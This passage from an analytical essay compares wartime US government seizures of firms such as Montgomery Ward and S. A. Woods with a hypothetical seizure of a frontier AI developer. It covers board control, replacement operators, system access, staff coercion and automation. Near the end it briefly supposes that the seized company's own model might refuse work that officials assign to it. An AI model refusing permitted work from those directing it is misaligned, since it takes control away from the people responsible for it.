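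Progress on the main union demands was much slower. The government had asked a court to confirm the seizure, and the War Department held back for fear of harming the case. A ruling against the government in January, reversed in June, prolonged the delay by several months. After that, the main obstacle was money. The Michigan Daily (1945) reported that the company had accused the Army of trespassing in the first week, and that Byron had replied that he was keeping a careful account of funds from business done before he arrived. But the two sides still had to settle who was entitled to the stores' earnings under the Army and who would pay for the wage increases.

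When the Army left Montgomery Ward in October 1945, it said it had paid out $1.2 million more than it had collected. Time's *Experiment Querulous* reports that the company gave the Army a check for $719,320 and kept the other $480,680 as compensation for lost goodwill, extra bookkeeping and higher wages. The Army had spent a further $450,000 on the occupation, mostly on the pay and upkeep of 140 people, and the company did not intend to cover that either. Another $800,000 in back-dated raises was still in dispute. The Army had hoped to pay these from the stores' earnings, but the stores never made enough. The article is not reliable on every point, since it wrongly places Avery's removal by soldiers in this seizure. But its figures are specific, and the official history also names company revenues as the chief difficulty after June.

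Most of the union's demands were in effect by the time the Army withdrew. Avery promptly canceled the membership rule and the collection of union dues but let the raises stand. A War Department official told the magazine, "We haven't accomplished a damned thing." This was too harsh, since the employees had gained higher pay. But the Army had controlled only ten of the company's 640 stores, along with some warehouses and mail-order operations, and it could not bind Avery after returning them.

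### Why outsiders could run these businesses

Murray could take over the South Boston shell plant because the Army, as the customer, had already set the specification and quantity and could judge the new operator by the shells it delivered. The work was also fairly ordinary. Murray's employees built machines for processing cotton, so they understood metalworking and could presumably learn to make shells without Dodge's help.

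The workers supported the government, too. The union at Woods had put off a strike because the War Labor Board promised to enforce its order. In Detroit, pickets marched away from the Ward stores waving American flags when the Army came. So most of the people who did the daily work had a reason to make the seizures succeed. According to Time, the Army officers ran the stores well enough that even Avery would find little to complain about.

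Of an AI developer's operations, its current service is the most like the shell plant. The model is finished and customers already use it, so a new operator could compare its speed and reliability with the previous week's. The next model has no such specification. Other companies use similar chips, but each developer has written much of its own training software, and an outsider would have to learn how it works before changing it safely. That makes the software more like the woodworking machines, for which only Woods could supply the parts.

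The researchers' reaction to a seizure is harder to predict. Some might welcome it if they thought their managers were taking reckless risks. But the government gave workers at Woods and Ward better terms than their employers had offered, and researchers who already have high pay and shares in the company might see nothing to gain. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. If the Woods workers had supported Dodge in the same way, Murray would have taken over a plant without a workforce.

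### Who could remove an AI developer's managers

Shareholders keep their votes in a seizure. The War Department could exclude Hill from the factory, but only the company's directors could appoint a new president. The same limit would apply to an AI developer. Officials who wanted the company to have cooperative managers would have to persuade whoever controls its board, and who that is differs a great deal among the leading developers.

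OpenAI is the closest to Air Associates. When it restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept about a quarter of the shares in the business and, more importantly, the right to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft had a slightly larger shareholding without that right. Officials could therefore concentrate on a small group of people who could replace the chief executive without a shareholder vote. But the events of 2023 would make those people cautious about doing so against the staff's wishes.

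At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so threatening the share price would give officials little leverage over them. The trustees are supposed to look after the company's public mission, and they might cooperate with the government or resist it, depending on what it wanted to do. A sufficiently large majority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without its consent, so officials could also approach the stockholders, though that would be slower.

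Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could replace DeepMind's head by an ordinary management decision. Alphabet itself is harder to influence because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold most of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. If they supported DeepMind's managers, other shareholders could not outvote them.

xAI is the clearest counterpart to Woods. SpaceX acquired it in February 2026, and Elon Musk is both SpaceX's chief executive and the holder of most of its votes. No board could remove him against his will for long. The government is a major customer of SpaceX and might threaten to withdraw its business, as the Army Air Forces did at Air Associates. But it also relies on SpaceX to launch satellites and astronauts, and could find, as the Air Forces did, that it had nowhere else to go at short notice.

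### Replacement operators

If the government could not get new managers from the owners, it would need an outside operator. A rival developer, a cloud provider, or a defense contractor might be able to do at least part of the work.

A rival developer would have the most suitable staff, because its researchers already train similar models. The Navy's seizure of Los Angeles Shipbuilding, where another shipyard took over, is a precedent for using a company from the same industry. But the rival would see the seized company's code, research plans and failed experiments, and its staff would still remember them after the seizure ended. It might also benefit if the seized company lost customers or if good researchers moved to its own teams. Murray's main business was cotton machinery, so it had much less to gain from damaging Woods.

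A cloud provider is a more natural choice if the government mainly wants to keep a service running. Microsoft, Amazon and Google operate the data centers and sell access to models that other companies have trained. They could keep a model available without understanding every decision that went into it. They would be less suited to directing research, because they train models of their own and are partly rivals of the developers. They are also investors. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic. An investor would probably take good care of a service that earned money, but it would have less reason to enforce an order that reduced the value of its shares.

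Defense contractors have staff with security clearances and long experience of government contracts. They could guard a site, control access to it or supervise a shutdown. But they do not train frontier models, so a contractor would have to rehire most of the developer's staff to continue research.

Any of these operators could bargain as Murray did. It might demand more chips, payment for its own researchers' time, or protection from lawsuits by the developer's owners. Once the old managers had gone and the operator had learned the systems, the government would find such demands hard to refuse.

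A takeover would be legally easier if the government already owned the facilities. The Navy owned an ordnance plant in Detroit that the Hudson Motor Car Company ran, and Time reported that a Navy officer handed out notices there announcing a change of operator. A government that owned data centers and hired a developer to train models there could write a similar right to change operators into the contract. It would still need to know of another company that could do the work.

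### What officers would have to control

Avery's telephone was useful to him because people at the other end were prepared to do what he asked. Dismissed executives of an AI developer would have telephones too. They might also have access to computer systems that carry out commands without anyone else's help, which is why putting them out of the building would achieve even less than it did in Chicago. To exclude them, officers would need control of at least the following:

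- Cloud accounts. The administrator of a cloud account can start and stop thousands of machines, delete stored data and give other people access, all from a laptop at home. (Copying the weights is a separate danger.) Avery would have needed a warehouse manager to shut a warehouse for him. The cloud provider could transfer the account to officials, but they would have to bring it into the plan before the dismissed executives had time to act.

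- Access credentials. These include the passwords, cryptographic keys and security devices by which people and programs identify themselves to a computer system. Officers who canceled them all would probably interrupt the service, because its programs use them to communicate with each other. Officers who left them in place might miss one that a former executive could use without any witness, whereas Avery had to speak to somebody. On the first morning at Woods, soldiers turned away about 25 workers whose badge numbers did not match their cards, and company officials had to identify them. An AI developer's security engineers would have to do the same for a far larger number of credentials.

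- Payment systems. Officials would need the bank accounts, the payroll and the service that collects customers' fees. Avery could have telephoned a bank to object to a payment, and the bank could have asked for proof of his authority. An executive whose login still worked might be able to redirect money or delay wages directly, although large transfers often need a second person's approval. The government would also need separate accounts from the first day, to avoid a dispute like the one over Ward's revenue.

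- Records. Byron's officers found Ward's books by searching the premises. An AI developer's code, experiment logs and internal messages are on servers, where someone with the right access could alter or delete them from another city. Avery could not have burned a ledger over the telephone without an accomplice. Officers would therefore want a complete copy before they announced any dismissals, and specialists who could tell whether something was missing.

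- Supplier contracts. A telephone would be nearly as useful here as it was to Avery. A dismissed executive could call the head of a chip or cloud company, perhaps an old acquaintance, and suggest delaying an order until the government had gone. The supplier might agree, since it would expect to deal with the same executive again. An order like the one at Woods would let officials exercise the developer's contractual rights, but they would also have to assure suppliers quickly that the government would pay.

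A takeover is harder if the developer shares its systems with a larger company. Byron had to take possession of Ward's head office because the company directed the seized stores from there, but he let company officials keep using it to run the more than 850 properties he had not seized. Google DeepMind similarly depends on Google's data centers and internal software. If officials seized only DeepMind, they would have to leave Google's administrators with access to DeepMind's systems, build a separate system, or take over systems that also run Google's search engine and email.

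## Strikers, draft threats and the right to quit: could skilled staff be made to work?

Officers who locked an AI developer's executives out of its systems would still need its engineers and researchers to work for them. Most workers at S. A. Woods and Montgomery Ward sided with the government. In other seizures, workers defied it, and officials used troops, draft notices, prosecutions and fines to get them back to work. These measures could end a strike, where workers meant to return, but they did much less to stop individuals from quitting for other jobs and almost nothing to make unwilling workers do their jobs well. An AI developer's staff would be more likely to resign or slow down than to strike.

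### Troops and draft notices at North American Aviation

When the Army seized North American Aviation in June 1941, the company was building about a fifth of the country's military aircraft. Its workers had broken a mediation agreement by striking, and the national leaders of their union, the United Automobile Workers, opposed the strike. About 2,000 pickets kept 1,000 men from going to work, according to *Strike Broken*, a newspaper report from 9 June. The police used tear gas, and the pickets threw the canisters back. A convoy of fifty trucks then brought in soldiers.

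Not all the workers returned at once. Another report, *American Plane Factory Strike*, counted 900 men on a night shift that normally had 6,000. By then 3,500 troops were at the plant, and some were patrolling the areas where returning workers lived. Telegrams invited about 8,000 strikers back and promised them protection. A press photograph dated 11 June, in the online archive Calisphere (1941), shows the last strikers filing through a gate. According to its caption, 7,000 day-shift workers were back.

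Meanwhile, three local draft boards moved against almost 100 of the strikers, The Pittsburgh Press reported in *Aviation plant strikers may lose draft deferment* (1941). One board sent out notices for medical examinations, reasoning that men who had stopped building aircraft had lost their claim to deferment as aircraft workers. The other two gave the strikers a chance to return to work first. Lewis Hershey, the director of the draft, then told local boards nationwide to cancel the deferment of anyone whose strike impeded the defense program. Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved, although his department generally opposed using the draft against strikes.

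The soldiers and the draft notices arrived almost together, so their effects are hard to separate. But clearing the gate probably mattered more than the draft threats, because 1,000 men had tried to get in before the Army came, and the draft boards had threatened fewer than 100. Many of the workers wanted to go back, and the soldiers made it safe. Soldiers outside an AI developer's office would have no such obstacle to remove, because a researcher who stayed away would be doing so by choice.

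### Penalties for strike leaders

Section 6 of the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 made it a crime to instigate, encourage or direct a strike, lockout or slowdown at a plant in the government's possession, or to pay benefits to the people taking part. The maximum penalty was a $5,000 fine and a year in prison. But workers did not violate the section merely by stopping work, refusing to continue or refusing to accept a job.

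In plants still under private control, the act required a union to give thirty days' notice of a dispute, and federal officials then held a secret ballot on whether the workers would permit a stoppage. TIME's *National Affairs*, written when Congress was preparing to undo the act, called it a confessed failure that had prevented no strikes. The magazine complained that the act had given unions a way to dramatize their threats.

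The Salem tanneries case suggests that the criminal penalties had some effect. Fairchild and Grossman think the seizure contributed to the settlement partly by making clear that another strike would lead to prosecutions. The leaders there had a union to protect and expected to keep working in the same tanneries.

Salem is the seizure in which skilled workers were most clearly the ones resisting, since they had formed the breakaway union. When the tanneries reopened, 82 percent of the workforce reported. This is less encouraging than it looks for a government that needs skilled people, because the figure also counts members of the established union, who had no quarrel with the government. If most of the missing 18 percent were skilled, the tanneries could have been short of the people they most needed. Some of the absentees may also have been taking a long weekend, because the reopening, on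 26 November 1943, fell on the day after Thanksgiving.

The largest penalties came from a coal strike. In November 1946, while the government still held the mines, John L. Lewis announced that his union's contract with the Interior Department had ended. A federal judge ordered him to withdraw the notice, which the miners would have understood as a call to strike. He did not, and they walked out. The judge fined Lewis $10,000 and the United Mine Workers $3.5 million for contempt of court, and within days Lewis sent the miners back.

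In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the fine on Lewis. It cut the union's fine from $3.5 million to $700,000, provided the union fully obeyed the court order; otherwise the union would owe the other $2.8 million. A 1932 law normally kept federal courts from forbidding strikes, but the Court ruled that it did not apply because the government was the miners' employer during the seizure.

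The judge could fine one organization with a large treasury and one man whom the miners obeyed, instead of having to find and punish hundreds of thousands of miners. Most AI researchers have no union, no strike fund and no elected leader who could send them back to work. A court could forbid somebody to organize a mass walkout, but the order would have little effect if the researchers had each decided to leave.

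### The draft as a threat

Officials kept threatening to draft strikers throughout the war. In 1944 white transit workers in Philadelphia struck because the company was promoting Black employees to drive streetcars. The Army took over, and draft boards received instructions to reclassify strikers for immediate induction. The draft threat was one of several measures that ended the strike. Afterward the Army referred four leaders to the draft authorities, who ordered two to report for induction.

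In May 1946, President Truman tried to go further by asking Congress for the power to draft workers who were striking against the government. He had seized the railroads on 17 May, but two unions struck anyway and stopped most of the country's trains. While he was addressing Congress on 25 May, an official told him in a note that the unions had settled on his terms. The House of Representatives passed the bill that evening by 306 votes to 13, but four days later the Senate voted 70 to 13 to remove the draft provision. Its opponents included Robert Taft, a Republican who gave his name to a law restricting unions the following year.

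Truman's threat may well have helped to end the strike, since the union leaders gave in before they could know how the Senate would vote. But we can't learn from it whether drafted engineers would have run the trains properly. The Senate considered the proposal after the emergency had passed, and it might have voted differently if the trains had still been stopped.

A draft threat is more awkward to use against people who change jobs one at a time. In January 1943 the draft authorities told local boards to take men in nonessential occupations even if they had families to support. The order was unpopular, and many boards ignored it. In December Congress passed a law that made fathers the last to be drafted. It also prohibited boards from calling men up by occupation, or as a group from one plant, except for physicians and certain other specialists. A draft aimed at one AI developer's researchers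 would have been illegal under that rule.

A year later James Byrnes, the director of war mobilization, tried again. He had the boards draft men under 38 who were not in essential work or who left an essential job without permission. The Army took more than 12,000 of them, few of whom were fit to serve. It planned to release those willing to work in war industry, but Colonel Ralph Gow, by then director of the Army's Industrial Personnel Division, argued that it was unrealistic to expect a man drafted for failing to work to be willing to work when the only alternative was to stay in uniform. According to Fairchild and Grossman, the Army sent none of these men back to industry, although they note that another historian thought most had gone.

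Anna Rosenberg, who oversaw wartime labor supply in New York, told Byrnes within weeks that his order was stopping many workers from leaving. But the official historians conclude that the program accomplished very little, and quote a journalist's estimate that at least 300,000 people left the most critical war jobs in January and February 1945 to look for peacetime work. By then most people expected the war to end soon, which made it worth some risk to find a job that would outlast it.

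### Why Congress never passed a national service law

The War Department wanted a law that would let officials assign civilians directly to jobs. Grenville Clark, a lawyer who had campaigned for the military draft, began pressing for one in early 1942. A bill introduced by Senator Warren Austin and Representative James Wadsworth in February 1943 would have required men aged 18 to 65 and women aged 18 to 50 to register. Officials would have asked for volunteers first, then assigned people to jobs if too few came forward. Those assigned would have received the same pay and hours as other workers at the plant they joined.

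Supporters compared these workers to soldiers, whom the government was already drafting. Britain also had national service. Opponents replied that a drafted worker would serve a profit-making employer rather than his country, and called this involuntary servitude. One witness feared that a local board in a place like Shubuta, Mississippi, would use the law to force Black workers into peonage. The two main union federations opposed the bill, as did the National Association of Manufacturers, which argued that there was "no substitute for the initiative and willing effort of free men".

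Some of the War Department's own labor experts doubted that national service would work in practice. They pointed out that an employer needs a particular skill in a particular place, and that the overworked volunteers who ran local draft boards were not qualified to match people to industrial jobs. One expert compared national service to a hair tonic that works only with vigorous massage. The bill died in committee.

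Congress came closest to passing a national service law in 1945, after the German counterattack in the Ardennes. President Roosevelt asked for one again, and the House voted 246 to 165 for a narrower bill that would have required men between 18 and 45 to stay in essential jobs or move into them. The War Department said the armed forces needed 900,000 more men and war industry another 700,000. Unions obtained the department's list of plants with shortages and checked them. A Curtiss-Wright plant that supposedly needed 2,600 workers was about to close for nine days. Bell Aircraft, reportedly short of 1,600, had laid off 500 on the day the union asked. The head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics explained that the department had counted the demand for workers without subtracting the supply, and that the real shortfall was about 200,000. The Senate passed a much weaker bill, then voted 46 to 29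 against a compromise with the House.

The unions could check the figures because the department had counted ordinary workers in ordinary plants. A government that wanted to keep a hundred AI researchers in their jobs could argue more plausibly that nobody else could replace them. But it would also be asking Congress to single out a few named people, when in 1943 Congress had forbidden draft boards to single people out even by occupation. It would then have to decide who could do what, which was also a problem for the War Department's experts.

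### What the Thirteenth Amendment bars

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery and involuntary servitude, except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice let prosecutors convict a worker of fraud for taking an advance on his wages and then quitting. During World War II, in *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Court struck down a similar Florida law and described the right to change employers as a worker's defense against bad treatment.

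An AI researcher who quit might therefore owe money under a contract, but the government could not use a criminal penalty to make the researcher stay in an ordinary civilian job. American courts also generally refuse to enforce a contract by ordering someone to perform personal services. They will sometimes forbid an employee to work for a competitor, but such an order does not require the employee to work.

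The Thirteenth Amendment does not bar every kind of compulsory service. In 1916 the Supreme Court allowed Florida to require men to work on the roads for a few days a year, and in 1918 it upheld the military draft. The Court never had to decide whether a wartime law could assign civilians to private employers, because Congress never passed one. The amendment also does not protect strikes in every circumstance, so courts could punish the miners' union leader, John L. Lewis, while leaving each miner free to look for another job.

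The most plausible way to compel AI researchers to work would be to draft them into the military. The president has had no general power to draft anyone since 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. Registration currently covers only men aged 18 to 25, which excludes women and most senior researchers. Congress could widen the rules, and the Selective Service System has had standby plans since the 1980s for one skills-based draft, of doctors and nurses. Even then, the government could order researchers to work but could not force them to come up with ideas.

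### Slow work

Wartime factories give some indication of what unwilling workers do when they stay. At Continental Motors in Detroit, an Army Air Corps representative reported more than a hundred deliberate slowdowns in less than a month of 1941. Somebody broke gear cutters, and an employee who had worked out how to get more out of certain machines found his clothes slashed in his locker. In a survey the following spring, 17 percent of workers in the Detroit area admitted slowing production, against 4 percent in Pittsburgh.

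Fairchild and Grossman write that managers often could not prove that a slowdown was happening, let alone prove its cause. Usually their one good clue was a fall in output. In a Des Moines aircraft plant, production dropped by more than a third when a regional labor board refused a wage increase, and it recovered as soon as the workers got an acceptable rate. At the Budd Wheel Company, unidentified men threatened to beat up two workers who were making 592 shells a shift unless they cut back to 550.

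Nobody could set a figure like 550 for AI research. Most experiments fail even when everybody is trying, so a lack of results is weak evidence that someone is holding back. A resentful researcher could run a careful experiment on an unimportant question, or notice a mistake in someone else's code and keep quiet. A colleague who suspected this might be equally resentful and not report it.

Slow work would be easier to spot if the government wanted only to keep an existing model available, because officials could measure the service much as the Des Moines managers could count aircraft parts. Engineers could still neglect maintenance, but the effects would probably show within weeks.

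### How the Manhattan Project got its scientists

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, needed the country's best physicists and chemists but did not conscript them. J. Robert Oppenheimer traveled to universities and persuaded people to join the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. They joined as civilians, and the University of California ran the laboratory under a government contract.

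The Army first intended to commission the Los Alamos scientists as officers. Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists whom Oppenheimer badly wanted, objected that military rank would interfere with scientific argument. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, agreed to keep the laboratory civilian at least during its experimental stage, and it remained civilian after that. Bacher accepted his post on the understanding that he would resign if the laboratory became military. Scientists could also leave. Joseph Rotblat did so at the end of 1944, after becoming convinced that Germany would not build a bomb. He was the only scientist known to have left the laboratory for reasons of conscience.

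The project did use drafted men. The Army formed a Special Engineer Detachment of soldiers with technical training, including machinists, chemists and engineers. By 1945 it had more than a thousand men at Los Alamos. Young civilian scientists also risked being drafted, since their deferments depended on their work. But the soldiers generally worked in groups led by civilians who had chosen to come.

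Richard Feynman supervised a group of these soldiers, who did calculations on punched-card machines. In his talk *Los Alamos from Below*, he recalled that they took nine months to do three problems when they had no idea what the numbers were for. After he got permission to tell them about the bomb, they worked nights, invented better methods and did nine problems in three months. Feynman may have exaggerated, and the better methods would have saved time whatever the men's mood. But if he was even roughly right, drafted technicians did far better work once they understood its purpose and believed in it.

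The government had two advantages in 1943 that it might not have with an AI developer. Many Manhattan Project scientists feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, and some had fled from him. No other employer could offer comparable work, because nobody else in the country had the uranium. An AI researcher might share a government's fear of a foreign competitor but still object to what officials wanted the model to do, and other companies would be hiring for similar work.

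### Why AI staff would be hard to hold

Unlike a tanner who lost his wages when he went on strike, some AI researchers could live without a salary for the rest of their lives. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, who worked for several years on the technical side of such a company, says that a surprising fraction of the core researchers have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is an insider's impression rather than a count. Newer and younger employees have less, and many would lose unvested shares if they resigned. However, a seizure could make those shares worth much less, which would remove a reason to stay just when the government needed one. The government could offer cash instead, but this would be very expensive.

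Since 1872, California has refused to enforce most contract terms that stop people from working for a competitor, so a researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately join Anthropic, although trade-secret law still prohibits taking files. Congress could override the California rule, but a ban on joining a rival would not force anyone to keep working for the seized company. Many of Google DeepMind's researchers are in London, where an American seizure order would have little direct force over them.

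Visas would give officials more leverage. A foreign employee on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has sixty days after a job ends to find another sponsor or make other arrangements to stay. The government could make quitting risky by signalling that it would process new applications slowly. jhallard suggests that it might also speed up renewals for companies that cooperated, or require security clearances for some work. But clearances are normally for citizens, so requiring them could exclude researchers the government needed. Threatened researchers could also go home, or to Canada or Britain, and work on AI there.

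The staff revolt that restored Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 showed how much influence this mobility can give employees. Within three days of his dismissal, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had promised them jobs, unless the board resigned and brought him back. The board had the legal power to choose a chief executive, but the company would have lost almost all its staff if the signatories had left.

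It is uncertain how many of those who signed would actually have left. Signing became easier as more colleagues did it, and the crisis had put in doubt a deal, valuing the company at about $86 billion, in which employees hoped to sell shares. Microsoft had also offered them jobs, and it had enough chips for all of them and a license to use OpenAI's technology. A government that had just seized OpenAI would probably warn Microsoft against making the same offer. Employees might then scatter among several companies, which would be slower and less tempting than moving together but would hurt the seized company about as much.

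The letters of 2026 were about the government itself. In February, during the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter called *We Will Not Be Divided*. It urged their leaders to refuse to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. More than a hundred Google staff made a similar appeal to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist. The signers were supporting a competitor, which suggests that their views were sincere. But signing a letter is easier than resigning. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within days, and although Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it, there was nothing like the mass departure threatened in 2023.

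### The case that coercion would defeat itself

jhallard combines wealth, mobility and conviction into an argument that a government would damage an AI developer by forcing it to obey. The essay follows an imaginary escalation. The Defense Department first obtains an existing Anthropic model, then a newer one, and finds that the newer model refuses some military requests because of how the company trained it. After a legal fight, the government compels the company to train a version without the refusals.

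The company delivers it, but takes twice as long as usual. People have stopped working late, communicate more formally and write memos to protect themselves. Over the next month or so, three or four important researchers leave, probably starting with those who work on model safety, since they have strong views and their work was the most affected. Their managers have to reorganize the teams. Newcomers take over systems they do not understand, and the delay spreads to projects unrelated to the government. Investors become nervous, the value of employees' shares falls, and people who joined for the money leave too, so the government ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind.

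The essay explicitly presents this as a thought experiment in which "the specifics are invented; the mechanisms are real". No government has put an AI developer through these steps, so the claim about mechanisms rests mostly on the writer's knowledge of how such companies work. The wartime slowdowns support the first step. The events of 2023 make the departures believable, though in that case the employees stayed once they got what they wanted.

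The weakest part of the essay's argument is the assumption that each step leads to the next. The Des Moines workers sped up again when their pay improved, and an AI developer's managers could also offer money, move objectors to other projects, or persuade the government to narrow its demand. Whether staff leave also depends on whether they have somewhere better to go. In the essay's main scenario, the government coerces one company while its rivals operate freely. If officials took over every leading American developer at once, a researcher who wanted to stay in the country would have fewer good alternatives, although new companies would soon appear if the law allowed them.

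The damage would also depend on why the government took the company. Three or four resignations in a month might matter little if officials wanted to keep a service running through an emergency, but could seriously set back an effort to build the next model.

### Whether automation would weaken the staff

jhallard also makes a strong argument that this protection may not last. AI developers are trying to automate their own research. At present a government has to worry about perhaps 200 researchers whom it cannot replace. If the company came to rely on some 15 executives overseeing automated work, the government could put pressure on them through board seats, regulation and personal liability, as it does with the heads of defense contractors. It might therefore gain control simply by waiting.

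Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures in September 2026 that seem to support this. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

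Both companies were reporting on their own products, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. Both also say that people remain in charge. Claude's share is work done under human supervision, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

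An outside test was less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's own description, in which the system carries out well-defined tasks and people decide which tasks are worth doing.

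If that is how the work divides, automation would weaken some employees' position much sooner than others'. Engineers who mainly write code to other people's instructions would become easier to replace, while researchers who can tell when an impressive result is wrong would become harder to replace, because the agents would produce far more results to check. Despite the 26 percent figure, losing a quarter of the staff could still do harm, because if one person supervises ten agents, that person's resignation could interrupt all ten.

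Automation would also help the people who leave. A researcher who joined a rival would have capable agents there too, and a small group could rebuild faster than it could have in 2023. The seized company would keep its own agents, but officials who used them to replace the departed staff would be relying on a model those staff had trained, and the model might refuse some of the work.

Bargaining power could shift toward the government if AI agents learned to choose good research questions and judge the answers reliably. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Officials who had such a system and the chips to run it would have much less to fear from resignations, though they would still need people of their own who could check its work.

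## Toledo and Cleveland, 1944: how short seizures ended

How employees and managers respond to a seizure depends partly on how long they expect it to last. An AI researcher might put up with Army officers for a month but look for another job if the officers seemed likely to stay for years. Most of the wartime seizures were short, and the one in Toledo, Ohio, lasted two days.

In late October 1944, workers at several Toledo war plants went on strike in a dispute between unions over which of them should represent a group of workers. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9496* of 3 November, reprinted by the American Presidency Project, listed eight companies, including the jeep maker Willys-Overland. Some of their plants were already on strike, and the order described the others as threatened. According to Frankfurter's list in the U.S. Supreme Court's steel decision, the Army took possession on 4 November,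 the strike ended on the 5th and the Army left on the 6th. The Army did not change the terms of employment.

### The sixty-day clause

The order required the Secretary of War to return each plant within 60 days after he determined that it had regained its pre-strike productive efficiency. This test was convenient because it compared a plant with its own recent past, so officials did not have to decide how productive a good machine shop should be. It also applied separately to each plant or part of a plant, so trouble at one company did not have to delay the return of another company's plant. In Toledo, the Army needed hardly any of the 60 days.

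But the clause was weaker than it looks. Under the 1943 act, the sixty days ran from the recovery itself, whereas under the order they ran from the Secretary's determination of recovery, which had no deadline. Roosevelt used the same wording in *Executive Order 9443* (American Presidency Project), the May 1944 order for Montgomery Ward's Hummer factory in Springfield, Illinois. The sixteen-day strike there ended when the Army arrived, but the Army stayed for more than thirteen months. The order also required the Army to observe the War Labor Board ruling that Ward had defied, and restoring production did not make Ward accept that ruling. At Hughes Tool, where there had been no stoppage to recover from, the government stayed for almost a year.

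### Cleveland Graphite Bronze

Cleveland Graphite Bronze made bearings for vehicles and aircraft. On 31 August 1944 it dismissed a worker named Elmer Torok for allegedly breaking a 75-cent lock to get into his locker, and 5,000 people went on strike. According to the Encyclopedia of Cleveland History's *Cleveland Graphite Bronze Seizure*, the company said the lock was the last of several incidents involving Torok, while the union, the Mechanics Educational Society of America, said the company had dismissed at least 18 people for petty reasons in two years. The regional War Labor Board passed the case to Washington, and on 6 September the plant reopened under Lieutenant Colonel George Lynn.

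The Army left in the second week of November because it believed the company and the union could work together again. Frankfurter's list adds that the union had agreed to arbitrate the grievance behind the strike. The plant had been back at work for about two months by then, so the legal limit may have made the Army leave sooner, but neither account mentions the limit.

Torok's case was still open. The union claimed victory, but the U.S. Conciliation Service, a federal mediation agency, eventually decided in the company's favor. The strike was also part of a larger contest, in which CIO unions tried to take the society's members until the society won an election in 1947. The Army could leave these disputes alone because it needed bearings, and the workers were making them again.

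### How long the seizures lasted

The 60 labor seizures from 1941 to 1946 on Frankfurter's list lasted a median of 71 days. Where the government returned properties in stages, the count ends at the first return.

| Length | Number of seizures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 days | 7 | Toledo plants; Montgomery Ward in Chicago |
| 15 to 60 days | 18 | North American Aviation; Salem tanneries |
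| 61 days to six months | 19 | Cleveland Graphite Bronze; coal mines from May 1943 |
| Six months to a year | 9 | Hughes Tool; Montgomery Ward in Detroit |
| More than a year | 7 | Hummer factory; S. A. Woods |

In the short seizures, the government wanted to end a strike, and anybody could see whether it had ended. The War Department was often glad to leave, and the owners were eager to resume control. The managers had usually stayed throughout, so returning the plant to its owners disrupted it very little.

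The government tended to stay longer if the owners were likely to undo its changes. In eleven of the sixty seizures, at least one change the government imposed, such as a union membership rule, ended when its possession did. The median length of those eleven seizures was 136 days, and only one was shorter than 90.

The seizures might also have lasted longer if the war had continued. Fifteen ended between 16 August and 14 September 1945, in the month after Japan surrendered. They included Hughes Tool and S. A. Woods, which the government had held for three years. In some of these cases the parties had settled, but in many the government probably left because the war no longer justified staying.

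Seizures meant to change how a business was run lasted even longer. The eight wartime seizures unrelated to labor disputes lasted a median of about a year. The shortest, at Brewster Aeronautical, lasted 32 days. Its majority shareholders put their votes in a trust that would support the new president for two and a half years, so the government could leave without its changes being undone. At Howarth Pivoted Bearings in Philadelphia, the Navy ran an inefficient plant for more than two years.

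### General Aniline and Film

The government held General Aniline & Film, a company that depended on research, for far longer than any of these. It made dyes, chemicals, photographic film and copying equipment in the United States. In 1942 the government took it as enemy property, arguing that its Swiss owners were a front for I.G. Farben, the German chemical combine. Time later called it by far the biggest of 434 enemy companies the government seized during the war, and the one it had held longest.

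The General Aniline case was much closer to nationalization than to a labor seizure, because officials took shares, not just plants. They used a vesting order, which made the government the owner of enemy property. The National Archives' *Office of Alien Property Records (RG 131)* counts 19,555 such orders between 1942 and 1953 and gives their purposes as keeping enemy countries from benefiting and using the companies' profits and products in the American war effort. The order for General Aniline, summarized in *Records of the Office of the Alien Property Custodian*, covered about 2.5 million shares. With more than 90 percent of the company, the government could choose the directors itself, which it could not do at Air Associates.

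At the start, in 1942, Time reported dismissals at the company, apparently prompted by fear of sabotage, while the Treasury and the Justice Department fought over which of them would control enemy property. Five former officers were under indictment for antitrust conspiracy.

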